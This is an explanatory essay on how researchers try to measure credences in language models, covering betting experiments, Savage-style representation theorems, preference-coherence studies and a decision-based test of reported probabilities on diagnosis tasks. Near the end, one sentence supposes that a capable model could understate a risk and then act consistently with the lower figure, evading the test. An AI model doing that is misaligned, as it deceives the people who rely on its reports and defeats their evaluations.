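In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in line with their apparent credences. They used 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small). Pal and colleagues measured each credence by asking the model to state a probability and, separately, by applying the Yes-No approximation to its probabilities of answering "T" and "F".

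They then gave the model the market's probability and asked it to bet up to $100 of imaginary money. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, which the market put at 0.454. They told the model to form an estimate, compare it with the market's and maximize a given utility function. With linear utility, the best bet is the whole $100 on the side that the market underprices, so the bet reveals only whether the model's credence is above or below the market's probability. With logarithmic utility, the best bet on "Yes" is a fraction (c − m)/(1 − m) of the capital, where c is the credence and m is the market's probability, so a researcher can infer the credence from the size of the bet. For example, if the model's credence in "Yes" on the revenue question is 0.554, it should bet about $18.30.

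Pal and colleagues first checked whether the models could do this for a fair coin, with a market that put heads at 0.25 or 0.75. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet the best amount every time. The other models, except Gemma, always chose the right side but often bet the wrong amount.

The results for the real questions were much worse. Pal and colleagues counted a bet as consistent if it was on the side favored by the measured credence, whatever its size. No model bet consistently more than 79% of the time under any utility function or measure of credence, and the GPT models bet inconsistently more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best amount, on average, than if they had bet nothing. Better calibrated models did not clearly do better. When Pal and colleagues measured credences from the "T" and "F" probabilities, better calibration was correlated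 with less consistent bets, though seven models provide only weak evidence.

The coin test makes it unlikely that GPT-4o chose the wrong side because it couldn't do the arithmetic. The bets weren't random either, since the directions a model chose under the two utility functions were about 85–90% correlated.

The mismatch may have arisen because the models' estimates changed between the two tasks. The first prompt didn't mention the market, while the second gave the market's price and asked for a fresh estimate. That estimate could differ from the first because of the prompt's wording, for example. If a model's first estimate was 0.44 and the market's was 0.454, a small increase would be enough to reverse the bet. Trust in the market can't fully explain the mismatch, because it should move an estimate toward the market's figure but not past it, so the best side to bet on would stay the same.

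Random changes of this kind would tend to bring the match rate down toward 50%, not below it, so the GPT models' results suggest a systematic difference between the tasks. The published prompt for logarithmic utility may have contributed, because its only worked example is a bet on "Yes". Since the measured credences were mostly below the market's figures, a general lean toward "Yes" could bring the match rate well under 50%. Yamin and colleagues also object that the study has no formal framework for testing when beliefs and actions should correspond.

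On the strong version of the betting account, a model's bets determine its credence, so no model in this study bet against its credence. The mismatches would instead show that stated probabilities and answer probabilities are poor guides to credence. Pal and colleagues say that models act against their beliefs, but that claim requires accepting the weak version and trusting the other measurements.

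Another experiment by Pal and colleagues suggests that those measurements do capture something that affects behavior. They challenged the models' answers to questions about science, mathematics, computer code and general facts, and recorded whether each model kept its answer. GPT-4o was more likely to keep an answer when its measured confidence was higher, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 across the four sets of questions, compared with 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o's measured confidence thus predicted when it would defend an answer much better than it predicted which side of a market it would take. The two experiments used different questions, but the contrast suggests that the betting task was at least partly responsible for the mismatches. These models are now several generations old, and Smolin and Wilder have since developed ways to test how far models follow the payoffs they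 are given, which researchers need to know before they can infer a credence from a bet.

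## Deriving credences from preferences

Preference-based accounts derive an agent's probabilities and values together from her preferences, so they don't need the betting account's assumptions about the value of money. They rely on a representation theorem, according to which an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility. On these accounts, her credences are the probabilities used to calculate that expected utility.

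### Savage's theorem

The American statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known representation theorem in 1954. It uses states, which are ways the world might be, and outcomes, which are the results the agent cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. A farmer choosing a crop might face this decision:

| | Wet summer | Dry summer |
|---|---|---|
| Plant rice | Large harvest | No harvest |
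| Plant wheat | Small harvest | Medium harvest |

If c(s) is the agent's credence in state s, and f(s) is the outcome of act f in that state, the expected utility of the act is

EU(f) = Σ c(s) × u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

Suppose the farmer's credence in a wet summer is 0.6, and the harvests have utilities of 10, 6, 3 and 0, from large to none. Rice then has an expected utility of 6 and wheat 4.2, so she prefers rice. Savage's theorem works in the opposite direction, deriving the 0.6 and the utilities from this preference and many others.

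His main axioms, in words, are:

- Ordering: of any two acts, the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and her preferences are transitive. If she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers f to h.
- Sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, those shared outcomes make no difference to which act she prefers.
- State independence: if she prefers one outcome to another, she still prefers it when she would get it only in some particular set of states, unless she treats those states as impossible.
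- Prize independence: which of two propositions she would rather have a prize depend on doesn't change with the prize.
- Nontriviality: she prefers at least one outcome to another.
- Small events: if she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into sets so improbable that changing an act's outcome in any one of them would not reverse the preference.

A further technical axiom covers acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

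The step from preferences to confidence is simple. Offer the agent a holiday if A is true, or the same holiday if B is true, with nothing otherwise. The difference between the expected utilities of the two offers is

(c(A) − c(B)) × (u(holiday) − u(nothing)).

If she wants the holiday, the second factor is positive, so she prefers the offer that depends on A exactly when she is more confident in A. It doesn't matter how much she wants the holiday. Because both offers have the same prize, this avoids the problem of the bettor whose square-root utility made her credence of 0.7 look like 0.49.

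We can put a number on the agent's credence in A by comparing A with a lottery in which she considers each of 1,000 tickets equally likely to be the one that wins. If she would rather have the holiday depend on A than on 699 of the tickets, but would rather have it depend on 701 tickets than on A, her credence in A is between 0.699 and 0.701. The small-events axiom guarantees that she can make such comparisons as finely as necessary. Her preferences among gambles with known probabilities then reveal her utilities.

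Savage proved that exactly one probability function fits the preferences, and that the utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. This uniqueness holds only among representations in which the agent maximizes expected utility and an outcome has the same utility in every state.

### Ramsey's and Jeffrey's versions

Ramsey had already sketched a theorem that measures utilities first. He looked for a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the agent in itself. If she prefers x to y but is indifferent between "x if it is true, y if it is false" and the reverse, her credence in it is ½. Ramsey used gambles on this proposition to find equal steps of utility. If the agent is then indifferent between getting z for certain and getting x if q is true and y if it is false, her credence in q is

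c(q) = (u(z) − u(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)).

With utilities of 10 for x, 7 for z and 0 for y, the credence is 0.7. Bradley's *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* stresses that measuring degrees of belief and justifying claims about how rational beliefs behave are separate problems, which decision theorists have often treated as one.

In Richard Jeffrey's version, an agent has preferences about which propositions are true, including propositions about her own acts. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. Suppose a party has two possible candidates, and someone assigns a value of 10 to a victory by the first and 4 to a victory by the second. If she assigns a value of 8.2 to a victory by the party, she must think that if the party wins, the winner is 70% likely to be the first candidate, since 0.7 × 10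 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Jeffrey's theorem has weaker uniqueness results than Savage's, because two probability functions can fit the same preferences but disagree about which of two propositions is more probable.

### The preferences these theorems need

In the simplest form of Savage's theory, the agent has preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. With ten states and five outcomes, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 of these assignments, which Savage calls acts, and about 48 trillion pairs to compare. The small-events axiom requires infinitely many states. Many of the acts are also impossible to perform. For every outcome there must be an act that produces it in every state, so the farmer needs a preference about an act that gives her a large harvest even in states where drought kills every crop.

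No person has formed all these preferences, but a researcher can ask a language model millions of questions, each in a new conversation. Whether the answers form a complete set of preferences depends on how the researcher measures completeness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures it by the probability that the model chooses one of the options offered. A model that always replied "A" would get a perfect score, even though it would be responding only to the label. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, ask each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and require the same choice both times, so a model that always replied "A" would fail.

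Questions about impossible acts are harder to interpret. A model will usually answer them, but if a preference is a disposition to choose an option when it is available, it is unclear what the model's answer is evidence of.

Savage's probabilities also leave out many propositions that matter to an agent, because his states have to be independent of which act the agent chooses. Whether a coding agent's next patch will pass the tests depends partly on which patch it writes, so Savage's theorem would not give the agent a credence that the patch will pass. Jeffrey's theorem can include such propositions, but it starts from how desirable the agent finds them, which is harder to observe than a choice.

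### How consistent models' preferences are

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of whether models' preferences fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers to reduce the effect of position.

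They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by one standard deviation of the difference, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. The fit improved with scale. The largest models had cycles, in which they preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, in under 1% of randomly selected triples. Random choices would produce cycles in 25%.

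These results concern values, but Mazeika and colleagues also tested uncertain options. Some options came with stated probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100. For others, the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the study compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the utilities of individual candidates winning. In both cases, the utility of the uncertain option was closer to its expected utility in larger models. The election question has the form of Jeffrey's theory, so a model's answers carry some information about its probabilities. But the study tested how closely the utilities matched expected utilities and did not derive a full set of credences from the preferences.

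The agreement is still informative because the utilities came from how consistently the model chose between outcomes, which doesn't guarantee that they will also predict choices between gambles. The utilities were less closely linked to the models' other decisions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

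In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that models' preferences must be intransitive because models sample their answers probabilistically. If a model chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C with probability 0.8 each, in separate conversations, its three answers will form a cycle 16% of the time. The cycle disappears if a researcher counts the majority choice over many runs as the preference. Goldstein allows that the problem may not arise within a single conversation, and distinguishes an agent that exists only in that conversation from the underlying model. One of these could therefore have consistent preferences even if the other does not.

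### Raising the value of an option

A utility function can fit the choices it was estimated from and still predict new ones badly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore turned some of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used into "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome that differed in one desirable or undesirable feature. One ladder began with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes and ended with the same person feeling happier than ever before. After using another model to check the order of the versions, they kept 100 ladders.

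They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, asking about each pair 20 times, half of them in reverse order. This gave 3,000 sequences of seven choice rates for each model. If a model values the higher versions more, it should choose a higher version over the alternative at least as often as a lower one. On average, only 59.5% of the sequences met this condition. When the models compared the versions directly with each other, their average accuracy was 97.3%.

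Scale did not reliably help, but reasoning usually did:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

According to a summary of *Incoherent Values?* by MINT, the lab behind the study, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared steps on the happiness ladder with saving an alligator from death. The model chose the person's happiness less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

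The test is strict enough that a sequence fails if a model chooses one version in 18 of 20 trials and the next in 17, although the model clearly prefers both versions to the alternative. A drop reverses a majority preference and creates a cycle only if it crosses 50%. Most sequences came close to the required pattern, since the best-fitting rising curve explained 93% of the variation on average. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that always picks the alternative passes. Opus 4.6's high score may partly reflect choice rates that changed little from step to step.

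The study weakens the claim that models have one consistent scale of value, but a researcher may not need such a scale to derive credences, because Savage's basic step requires only one prize that the model reliably prefers to nothing. Some subjects look more suitable for this prize than others. With reasoning on, models met the condition in 89% of the sequences about saving lives and species, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. The researcher could ask the model to choose between saving an animal if A is true and saving it if B is true.

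### A model's own preferences and a goal it was given

Tak and colleagues tested four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to derive utilities from choices between gambles. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, make up Savage's ordering axiom. Continuity implies that if an agent prefers gamble L to M and M to N, the agent is indifferent between M and some mixture of L and N. Independence implies that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportion does not reverse the agent's preference between them.

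In the continuity test, the model chose between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. The chance of $30 rose in steps of 5 percentage points, and the model should switch from the $20 to the gamble just once as it rises. In one question testing independence, the model chose between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not.

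The questions about continuity and independence told the model to maximize its monetary gain, so passing them shows that it can work out how to follow a given goal, not that it has consistent preferences of its own. The completeness and transitivity prompts did not always supply a goal, but the reasoning models still tended to choose the option with the highest average payoff when none was given. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models' risky choices were closer to rational and hardly changed with the order or framing of the options. Its comparisons of open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key factor. Such training could make a model better at calculating expected values without making it want money.

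One transcript published by Tak and colleagues illustrates the problem. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had to choose between $20 and $30. In its reasoning, it wrote that it had no personal preferences and could not receive money, and it concluded that the right answer was "Indifferent", but its final answer was the $30.

A borrowed goal is less of a problem for measuring credences than for measuring values. A broker who invests for a cautious client adopts the client's attitude to risk but uses her own expectations about the market. A model that follows a stated utility function may likewise use its own probabilities. Pal and colleagues took this approach in their market experiment, where the models often did not bet in line with their measured credences. Yamin and colleagues test reported probabilities against decisions without assuming a known utility function.

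The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern gambles whose probabilities the prompt supplies, so satisfying them does not show that a model has credences. In another experiment, Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown mix of winning and losing chances. It strongly preferred the known chance. Suppose it would also prefer a known 50% chance to a bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls, whichever color won. By Savage's basic step, it would be less than 50% confident in each color, although one of them must be drawn, so no probability function fits both preferences. Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion, and some regard it as reasonable caution.

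### Testing for credences with finitely many choices

Savage's theorem applies to an infinite set of preferences, and no finite set of data can violate axioms like continuity. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes testing language models with theorems made for finite data. One of these, by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, gives the exact conditions under which a set of purchases fits some probabilities and some utility function for money.

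In such a test, the model divides a budget between tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry, then does so again at different prices. The theorem assumes that each extra dollar matters no more to the agent than the one before. Such an agent has a reason to hold more rain tickets than dry tickets only if rain tickets are cheap relative to her credence in rain. If she holds more rain tickets when they cost $0.60 and dry tickets cost $0.40, her credence in rain is at least 0.6. If she holds more dry tickets when both cost $0.50, her credence in rain is at most 0.5, so no single credence fits both purchases. If she had instead bought more dry tickets at the first prices and more rain tickets at the second, any credence from 0.5 to 0.6 would fit.

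The theorem extends this reasoning to any number of states and purchases. A model passes if and only if its choices fit some such probabilities and utilities, so no further test of the same choices could show a violation. Andrews adds a score for how far a failing model is from passing. As of August 2026, he had found no study applying this kind of test to a language model. The existing evidence thus covers parts of what a preference-based account needs, but not the combination of beliefs and values that would yield credences.

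Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, because we shouldn't expect its answers as a weather forecaster to match its answers in another role. This makes passing the test more likely to be informative, but any credences the test revealed might belong only to the model in that role. Passing also wouldn't make the probabilities sensible, just as coherence doesn't.

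### From "can be represented as" to "has"

Even a model that satisfied all of Savage's axioms would only choose *as if* it had the credences his theorem derives from its preferences. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) illustrate the difference with a cash machine, which can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one.

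Meacham and Weisberg also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and believes a certain act would do so, yet he still prefers the act that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him his old credences, which no longer describe his state of mind. One might object that this case is impossible because credences and desires necessarily produce matching preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is a substantial claim about psychology, which the theorem doesn't prove.

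They draw on the philosopher David Christensen to argue that the claim is implausible for people. Beliefs are connected to emotion, perception and memory as well as preference, and these connections can conflict. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. Similarly, a model that had learned in post-training to avoid gambling might decline a bet however confident it was of winning.

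This objection is weaker against a more moderate view, often called preference functionalism. On this view, preferences largely determine an agent's credences, but the credences may still be separate states that cause the preferences. Its defenders can also use other evidence, such as how the agent responds to new information, and do not need Savage's theorem. There are representation theorems for less demanding theories of choice, some of which allow incoherent credences. A model that violates Savage's axioms could therefore still have credences on this view, though their values would depend on the theory chosen.

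Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argues that preferences fitting coherent credences also fit degrees of belief that violate the probability axioms, unless one simply assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. For example, squaring every probability in Savage's representation turns credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain into degrees of belief of 0.25 in each, which sum to only 0.5. If the agent weights each outcome by the square root of her degree of belief in its state, she makes the same choices as before.

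Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* asks whether such alternatives describe different psychologies or are just notations for the same one. The squared numbers keep the order of confidence, and anyone who knows the rule can convert them back. If they are only a notation, Zynda's example gives no more reason to doubt that credences are real than the Fahrenheit scale gives to doubt that temperatures are real. But if they describe a different psychology, a model's choices alone cannot show whether its credences are coherent. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also points out that these theorems don't guarantee that probabilities built from preferences match degrees of belief. He would rather start from probabilities justified by closeness to the truth and use them to work out what an agent should prefer.

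### State-dependent values and the Zen monk

A different uniqueness problem arises even if the agent maximizes expected utility. Suppose an AI agent has a credence of 0.4 that a program contains a hidden bug, and it values extra testing time at 1.5 units if there is a bug and 1 unit if there isn't. Getting the extra time only if there is a bug has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, and getting it only if there is no bug has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The agent is indifferent between the two offers, so anyone who applies Savage's basic step will conclude that its credence is 0.5.

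Checking the axioms may not reveal the error. If a bug multiplies the utility of every outcome by 1.5, the agent's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms and match those of an agent with a credence of 0.5 and constant utilities. The same indifference would fit a credence of 0.2 if the time were worth four times as much when there is a bug. Meacham and Weisberg note that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent agents whose utilities depend on the state. Andrews points to a version of the finite test that allows such utilities, but choices then constrain the probabilities much less.

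A researcher can reduce this problem by choosing a prize whose value does not depend on A, or by telling the model to maximize points that are worth the same in every state. The instruction helps only if the model follows it. By giving it, the researcher also supplies the values that were supposed to come from applying the theorem to the model's preferences.

Eriksson and Hájek's indifferent Zen monk presents the opposite difficulty, because he has no preferences from which to derive credences. He violates Savage's nontriviality axiom, and if his utilities are all equal, any probabilities fit his indifference. Yet he could be nearly certain that the sun will rise tomorrow and doubtful that it will rain. If that is possible, credences can exist without the preferences that are supposed to define them, and a model without preferences could have credences too.

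A defender of the preference-based account can answer that the monk would prefer some offers to others if he cared about something. Researchers can try a version of this with a language model by giving it a goal and observing its choices. But those choices reveal the model's earlier credences only if adopting the goal leaves them unchanged. Anyone who assumes this already treats credence as something that exists before the preferences and helps produce them.

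## Checking a reported probability against decisions

A more modest approach than Savage's is to take a probability that a language model reports and check whether the model's decisions fit it. Pal and colleagues did this with bets, but they had to tell the models which utility function to maximize. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a later version of *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues developed a test that doesn't require knowing the model's utilities. They present it as a way to apply the "use" criterion, a philosophical requirement that a system's beliefs play a part in what it does.

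The researcher gives a model some evidence x, such as a patient's symptoms, and asks for the probability p that the patient has a certain disease. In a separate conversation, so that the model can't match its action to a number it has just written, the researcher gives it the same evidence and asks it to choose an action. The researcher also knows the outcome θ, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, but does not give it to the model.

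### A nearly rational agent

The test asks whether an agent with credence p could have made the model's decisions. An exact expected-utility maximizer would be a poor comparison, because a model can choose different actions when it sees the same evidence twice. Yamin and colleagues therefore use a broader class of agents, called perturbed utility maximizers. Such an agent gives each action a a probability λₐ, and it picks the probabilities that maximize

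Σ λₐ × EU(a) − C(λ), where EU(a) = p × u(a, 1) + (1 − p) × u(a, 0).

Here u(a, 1) is the utility of action a if the patient has the disease, and u(a, 0) is its utility if the patient doesn't. C is a penalty on some patterns of choice. It must be strictly convex, which means that a mixture of two different patterns always has a lower penalty than the average of their penalties.

Different penalties describe different agents. If the penalty is the negative entropy of the choice probabilities, which is lowest when all actions are equally likely, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(EU(a)). Given two actions whose expected utilities differ by 1, it chooses the better one about 73% of the time. Another penalty grows as the agent departs from a default policy, much like the penalty that keeps a model close to its pretrained version during post-training.

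The utilities may depend on the action and the outcome but not on other details of the evidence. Without this restriction, any behavior would pass the test, because one could always choose utilities that favor whatever the model did in each case. The drawback is that a model that avoids a treatment in older patients because of its side effects may fail the test if age also predicts the disease in a way that the model's reported probability leaves out.

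### Sufficiency

For any perturbed utility maximizer, the evidence affects the choice only through the credence. Once the credence is known, the action is a random draw with fixed odds and carries no further information about the outcome. So if the reported probability p is the agent's credence, the action a and the outcome θ must be independent given p. Yamin and colleagues call this condition belief sufficiency.

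This model appears to violate it:

| Patient | Reported probability of disease | Action | Has the disease? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | Treat | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | Don't treat | No |

With two patients, this could easily be luck. But suppose the model reports 0.6 for each of 200 patients and treats 100 of them. Suppose also that 90 of the treated patients and 30 of the untreated ones have the disease. Something in the evidence must have influenced the model's decisions without affecting its reports. The reports are still perfectly calibrated, since 120 of the 200 patients (60%) have the disease.

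We can measure the size of the violation by how much the action helps to predict the outcome. Predicting 0.6 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.24. Predicting 0.9 for treated patients and 0.3 for untreated ones reduces the error by 37.5%, to 0.15.

Unusual attitudes to risk can't explain such a result. Yamin and colleagues prove that sufficiency also holds for agents who weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities when they choose, provided the evidence affects their choices only through their credences. This is an advantage over the betting method, because such attitudes can bias its results.

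Imprecise reporting is a more serious alternative explanation. A model with a credence of 0.57 that one patient has the disease and 0.63 that another does might report 0.6 for both but treat only the second. Random variation in the reports has a similar effect, because the action is then a second, partly independent indication of the credence. A violation therefore shows that a single report doesn't fully summarize what guides the model's decisions, but not that the model has no credence.

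### Monotonicity

A reported probability could satisfy sufficiency and still be unrelated to the model's choices. Yamin and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports random numbers and acts at random. They therefore also require choices to shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises.

Let dₐ = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), which is how much more an action is worth if the patient has the disease. The expected utility of the action is then u(a, 0) + p × dₐ, so an increase in p favors actions with a high dₐ. Suppose the agent chooses with probabilities qₐ at credence p and q′ₐ at a higher credence p′. It does at least as well with q as with q′ at p, and at least as well with q′ as with q at p′. Adding these two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves

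(p′ − p) × Σ (q′ₐ − qₐ) × dₐ ≥ 0.

So the average of dₐ, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action, can't fall as the credence rises. For example, dₐ might be 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for deferring the decision and 0 for ruling the disease out. If a model chooses these actions 10%, 30% and 60% of the time when it reports 0.2, the average is 0.25. If it chooses them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time when it reports 0.7, the average rises to 0.70. With more than two possible outcomes, the requirement becomes a more general condition called cyclic monotonicity.

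Since the researcher doesn't know the utilities, the test looks for any values of dₐ, not all equal, that make the average rise. This makes the test very permissive. A model that diagnosed the disease less often as its reported probability rose could pass, because an agent that wanted to misdiagnose patients would choose the same way.

### What passing the test shows

Any perturbed utility maximizer that reports its credence satisfies both conditions. Yamin and colleagues also prove the converse, that data satisfying both conditions always fit some such agent. The agent they construct takes the reported probability as its credence and chooses each action as often as the model did at that probability. Monotonicity ensures that some penalty makes these choices optimal, though the penalty may be convex without being strictly convex. The agent responds only to the reported probability, but sufficiency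 ensures that it also reproduces the relationship between the model's actions and the outcomes.

So a researcher who has only reports, actions and outcomes, and assumes nothing about utilities, has nothing further to test. But the proof shows only that some agent with those credences would produce the same data. Like Savage's theorem, it doesn't show that the model is such an agent. Yamin and colleagues describe passing the test as closer to failing to refute the report than to proving that the model believes it.

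A model that deferred for every patient would pass the test, because its actions would carry no information and its choices would never shift in the wrong direction. It would behave like an agent that faces an enormous penalty for doing anything else. Passing is informative only if the model's actions vary.

The test also can't detect a consistent distortion in the reports. For example, a model with credence c might always report c², so that it reports 0.64 when its credence is 0.8. Squaring loses no information and keeps the credences in the same order, so the reports satisfy both conditions whenever the credences do. Without knowing the utilities, nobody can tell from the decisions whether the model's credence is 0.64 or 0.8. The test can show that a report contains the information behind the model's decisions, but not that the reported number equals the model's credence.

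The test also does not rule out deception. A sufficiently capable model could understate a risk and then make decisions consistent with the lower estimate.

### Results from four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues used records of heart disease and diabetes, along with two statistical models of childhood illness built by a pediatric expert, one for fever and one for crying. They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases from each task, repeating each case five times. The language models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

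Yamin and colleagues estimated how much information the action carried about the outcome once the report was known, and found that sufficiency failed in all 16 model-task pairs. To see how much this mattered, they trained one algorithm to predict outcomes from the reports alone and another to predict them from the reports and actions together. They checked monotonicity by sorting the reports into five groups, from lowest to highest.

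| Model | Average reduction in squared error from adding the action | Tasks with strictly monotone choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The violations of sufficiency were often too small to matter in practice. Adding the action clearly improved the predictions in only 8 of the 16 pairings. The problem was most consistent for heart disease, where the average reduction was about 16%, compared with 2% for fever. Recalibrating the reports to match observed frequencies did not remove the violations, because it can change what a report of 0.6 is taken to mean but can't separate two patients who both received it.

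Choices were strictly monotone in nine pairings. Six others were compatible with the weaker requirement that choices never shift in the wrong direction, and Llama narrowly violated even that requirement on the fever task. No model was strictly monotone on the diabetes task. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, adding the action didn't improve the diabetes predictions at all, but this may be weak evidence about its reports. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found that models almost always deferred in some of these settings.

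Some of the failures may come from random variation, since repeated reports about the same case typically differed by about 0.1. Smolin and Wilder, whose tests included the newer GPT-5.6 and GLM-5, inferred beliefs from many responses instead of a single report and found average violations below 5% for highly capable models. They measured violations differently, so the figures can't be compared directly, but the result suggests that the failures of 2025 models are weak evidence about current ones.

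### What changes the reports and the decisions

A credence should not depend on how a researcher asks for it. When Yamin and colleagues told the models that their reports would receive a quadratic score, GPT-5's and DeepSeek's reports changed about as much as they did when the same question was repeated. Llama's changed by 0.22 on average, more than twice its usual variation.

In the follow-up, Yamin and colleagues stated the penalties for a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral before asking for the probability. These penalties have no bearing on whether the patient is ill, yet for every model except Llama, the reported probabilities became worse summaries of the information behind the decisions. Perhaps the penalties led the models to shift their estimates toward the safer answer.

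They also gave each model the probability it had reported in a separate conversation, then asked it for a decision. The models became more decisive, as though the penalty for deferring had risen. Repeating the probability should have made little difference if it had already been guiding their decisions. The share of cases in which GPT-5 with high reasoning made the choice implied by its reported probability and estimated penalties rose from 75% to 100%. The added number may have acted partly as a hint that the researcher expected a diagnosis, but the result is still evidence that models don't normally decide by first producing the probability they would report and then applying a fixed rule to it.

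### Coherence is a separate matter

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the reported probabilities were consistent with one another. Under the law of iterated expectation, the probability of a disease must equal the average of its probabilities given each possible value of another fact, weighted by the probability of each value. Suppose a model reports a 0.4 probability that a patient is obese, and a probability of diabetes of 0.5 if the patient is obese and 0.2 if not. Its overall probability of diabetes should then be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32.

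The models' reports typically departed from this rule by much more than did the predictions of an algorithm trained on the correct probabilities. No model was consistently the most coherent, and models that did well on the decision tests were not necessarily coherent.

The two kinds of test can disagree because the decision tests compare a report about a patient with an action concerning that patient, whereas the law of iterated expectation compares several reports with each other. A model could report 0.45 in the diabetes example and use 0.45 in all its decisions about the patient. Its decisions would then fit the reported probability even though its reports were incoherent. Anyone who treats probabilism as a norm that believers can violate should therefore not use coherence to test whether a reported probability guides action.

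### Known costs and correct probabilities

Researchers can check the numerical value of a reported probability if they specify the utilities. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a table of past cases and asked about a new case. Each past case had up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. They generated the tables themselves, so they knew the correct probability.

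In separate conversations, Sun and colleagues asked a model for the probability of a positive outcome and for a decision about whether to label the case positive. They stated the loss from a false positive, F, and from a false negative, N. An agent with credence p expects to lose (1 − p) × F by labeling the case positive and p × N by labeling it negative, so it should choose the positive label when p is at least F/(F + N). They varied the losses to set this threshold at values from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. A model that chooses the positive label at thresholds up to 0.7 and the negative label from 0.8 upward acts as if its credence were between 0.7 and 0.8. Varying the threshold is similar to finding a betting rate by changing the price of a ticket.

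They then divided the model's regret into two parts. Regret is the expected loss from the model's decision minus the expected loss from the best decision. Belief loss is the regret the model would have if it acted on its reported probability. The optimization residual is the actual regret minus the belief loss.

For example, suppose the correct probability is 0.7, the false-positive cost is 6 and the false-negative cost is 4. The threshold is then 0.6. The positive label has an expected cost of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and the negative label has an expected cost of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. A model that reports 0.5 is below the threshold, so by its own estimate it should choose the negative label, which gives a belief loss of 2.8 − 1.8 = 1. If it chooses the negative label, its regret is 1 and its residual is 0. If it chooses the positive label, its regret is 0 and its residual is −1, so its decision is better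 than its report, as with the model that treated only the patient who was ill.

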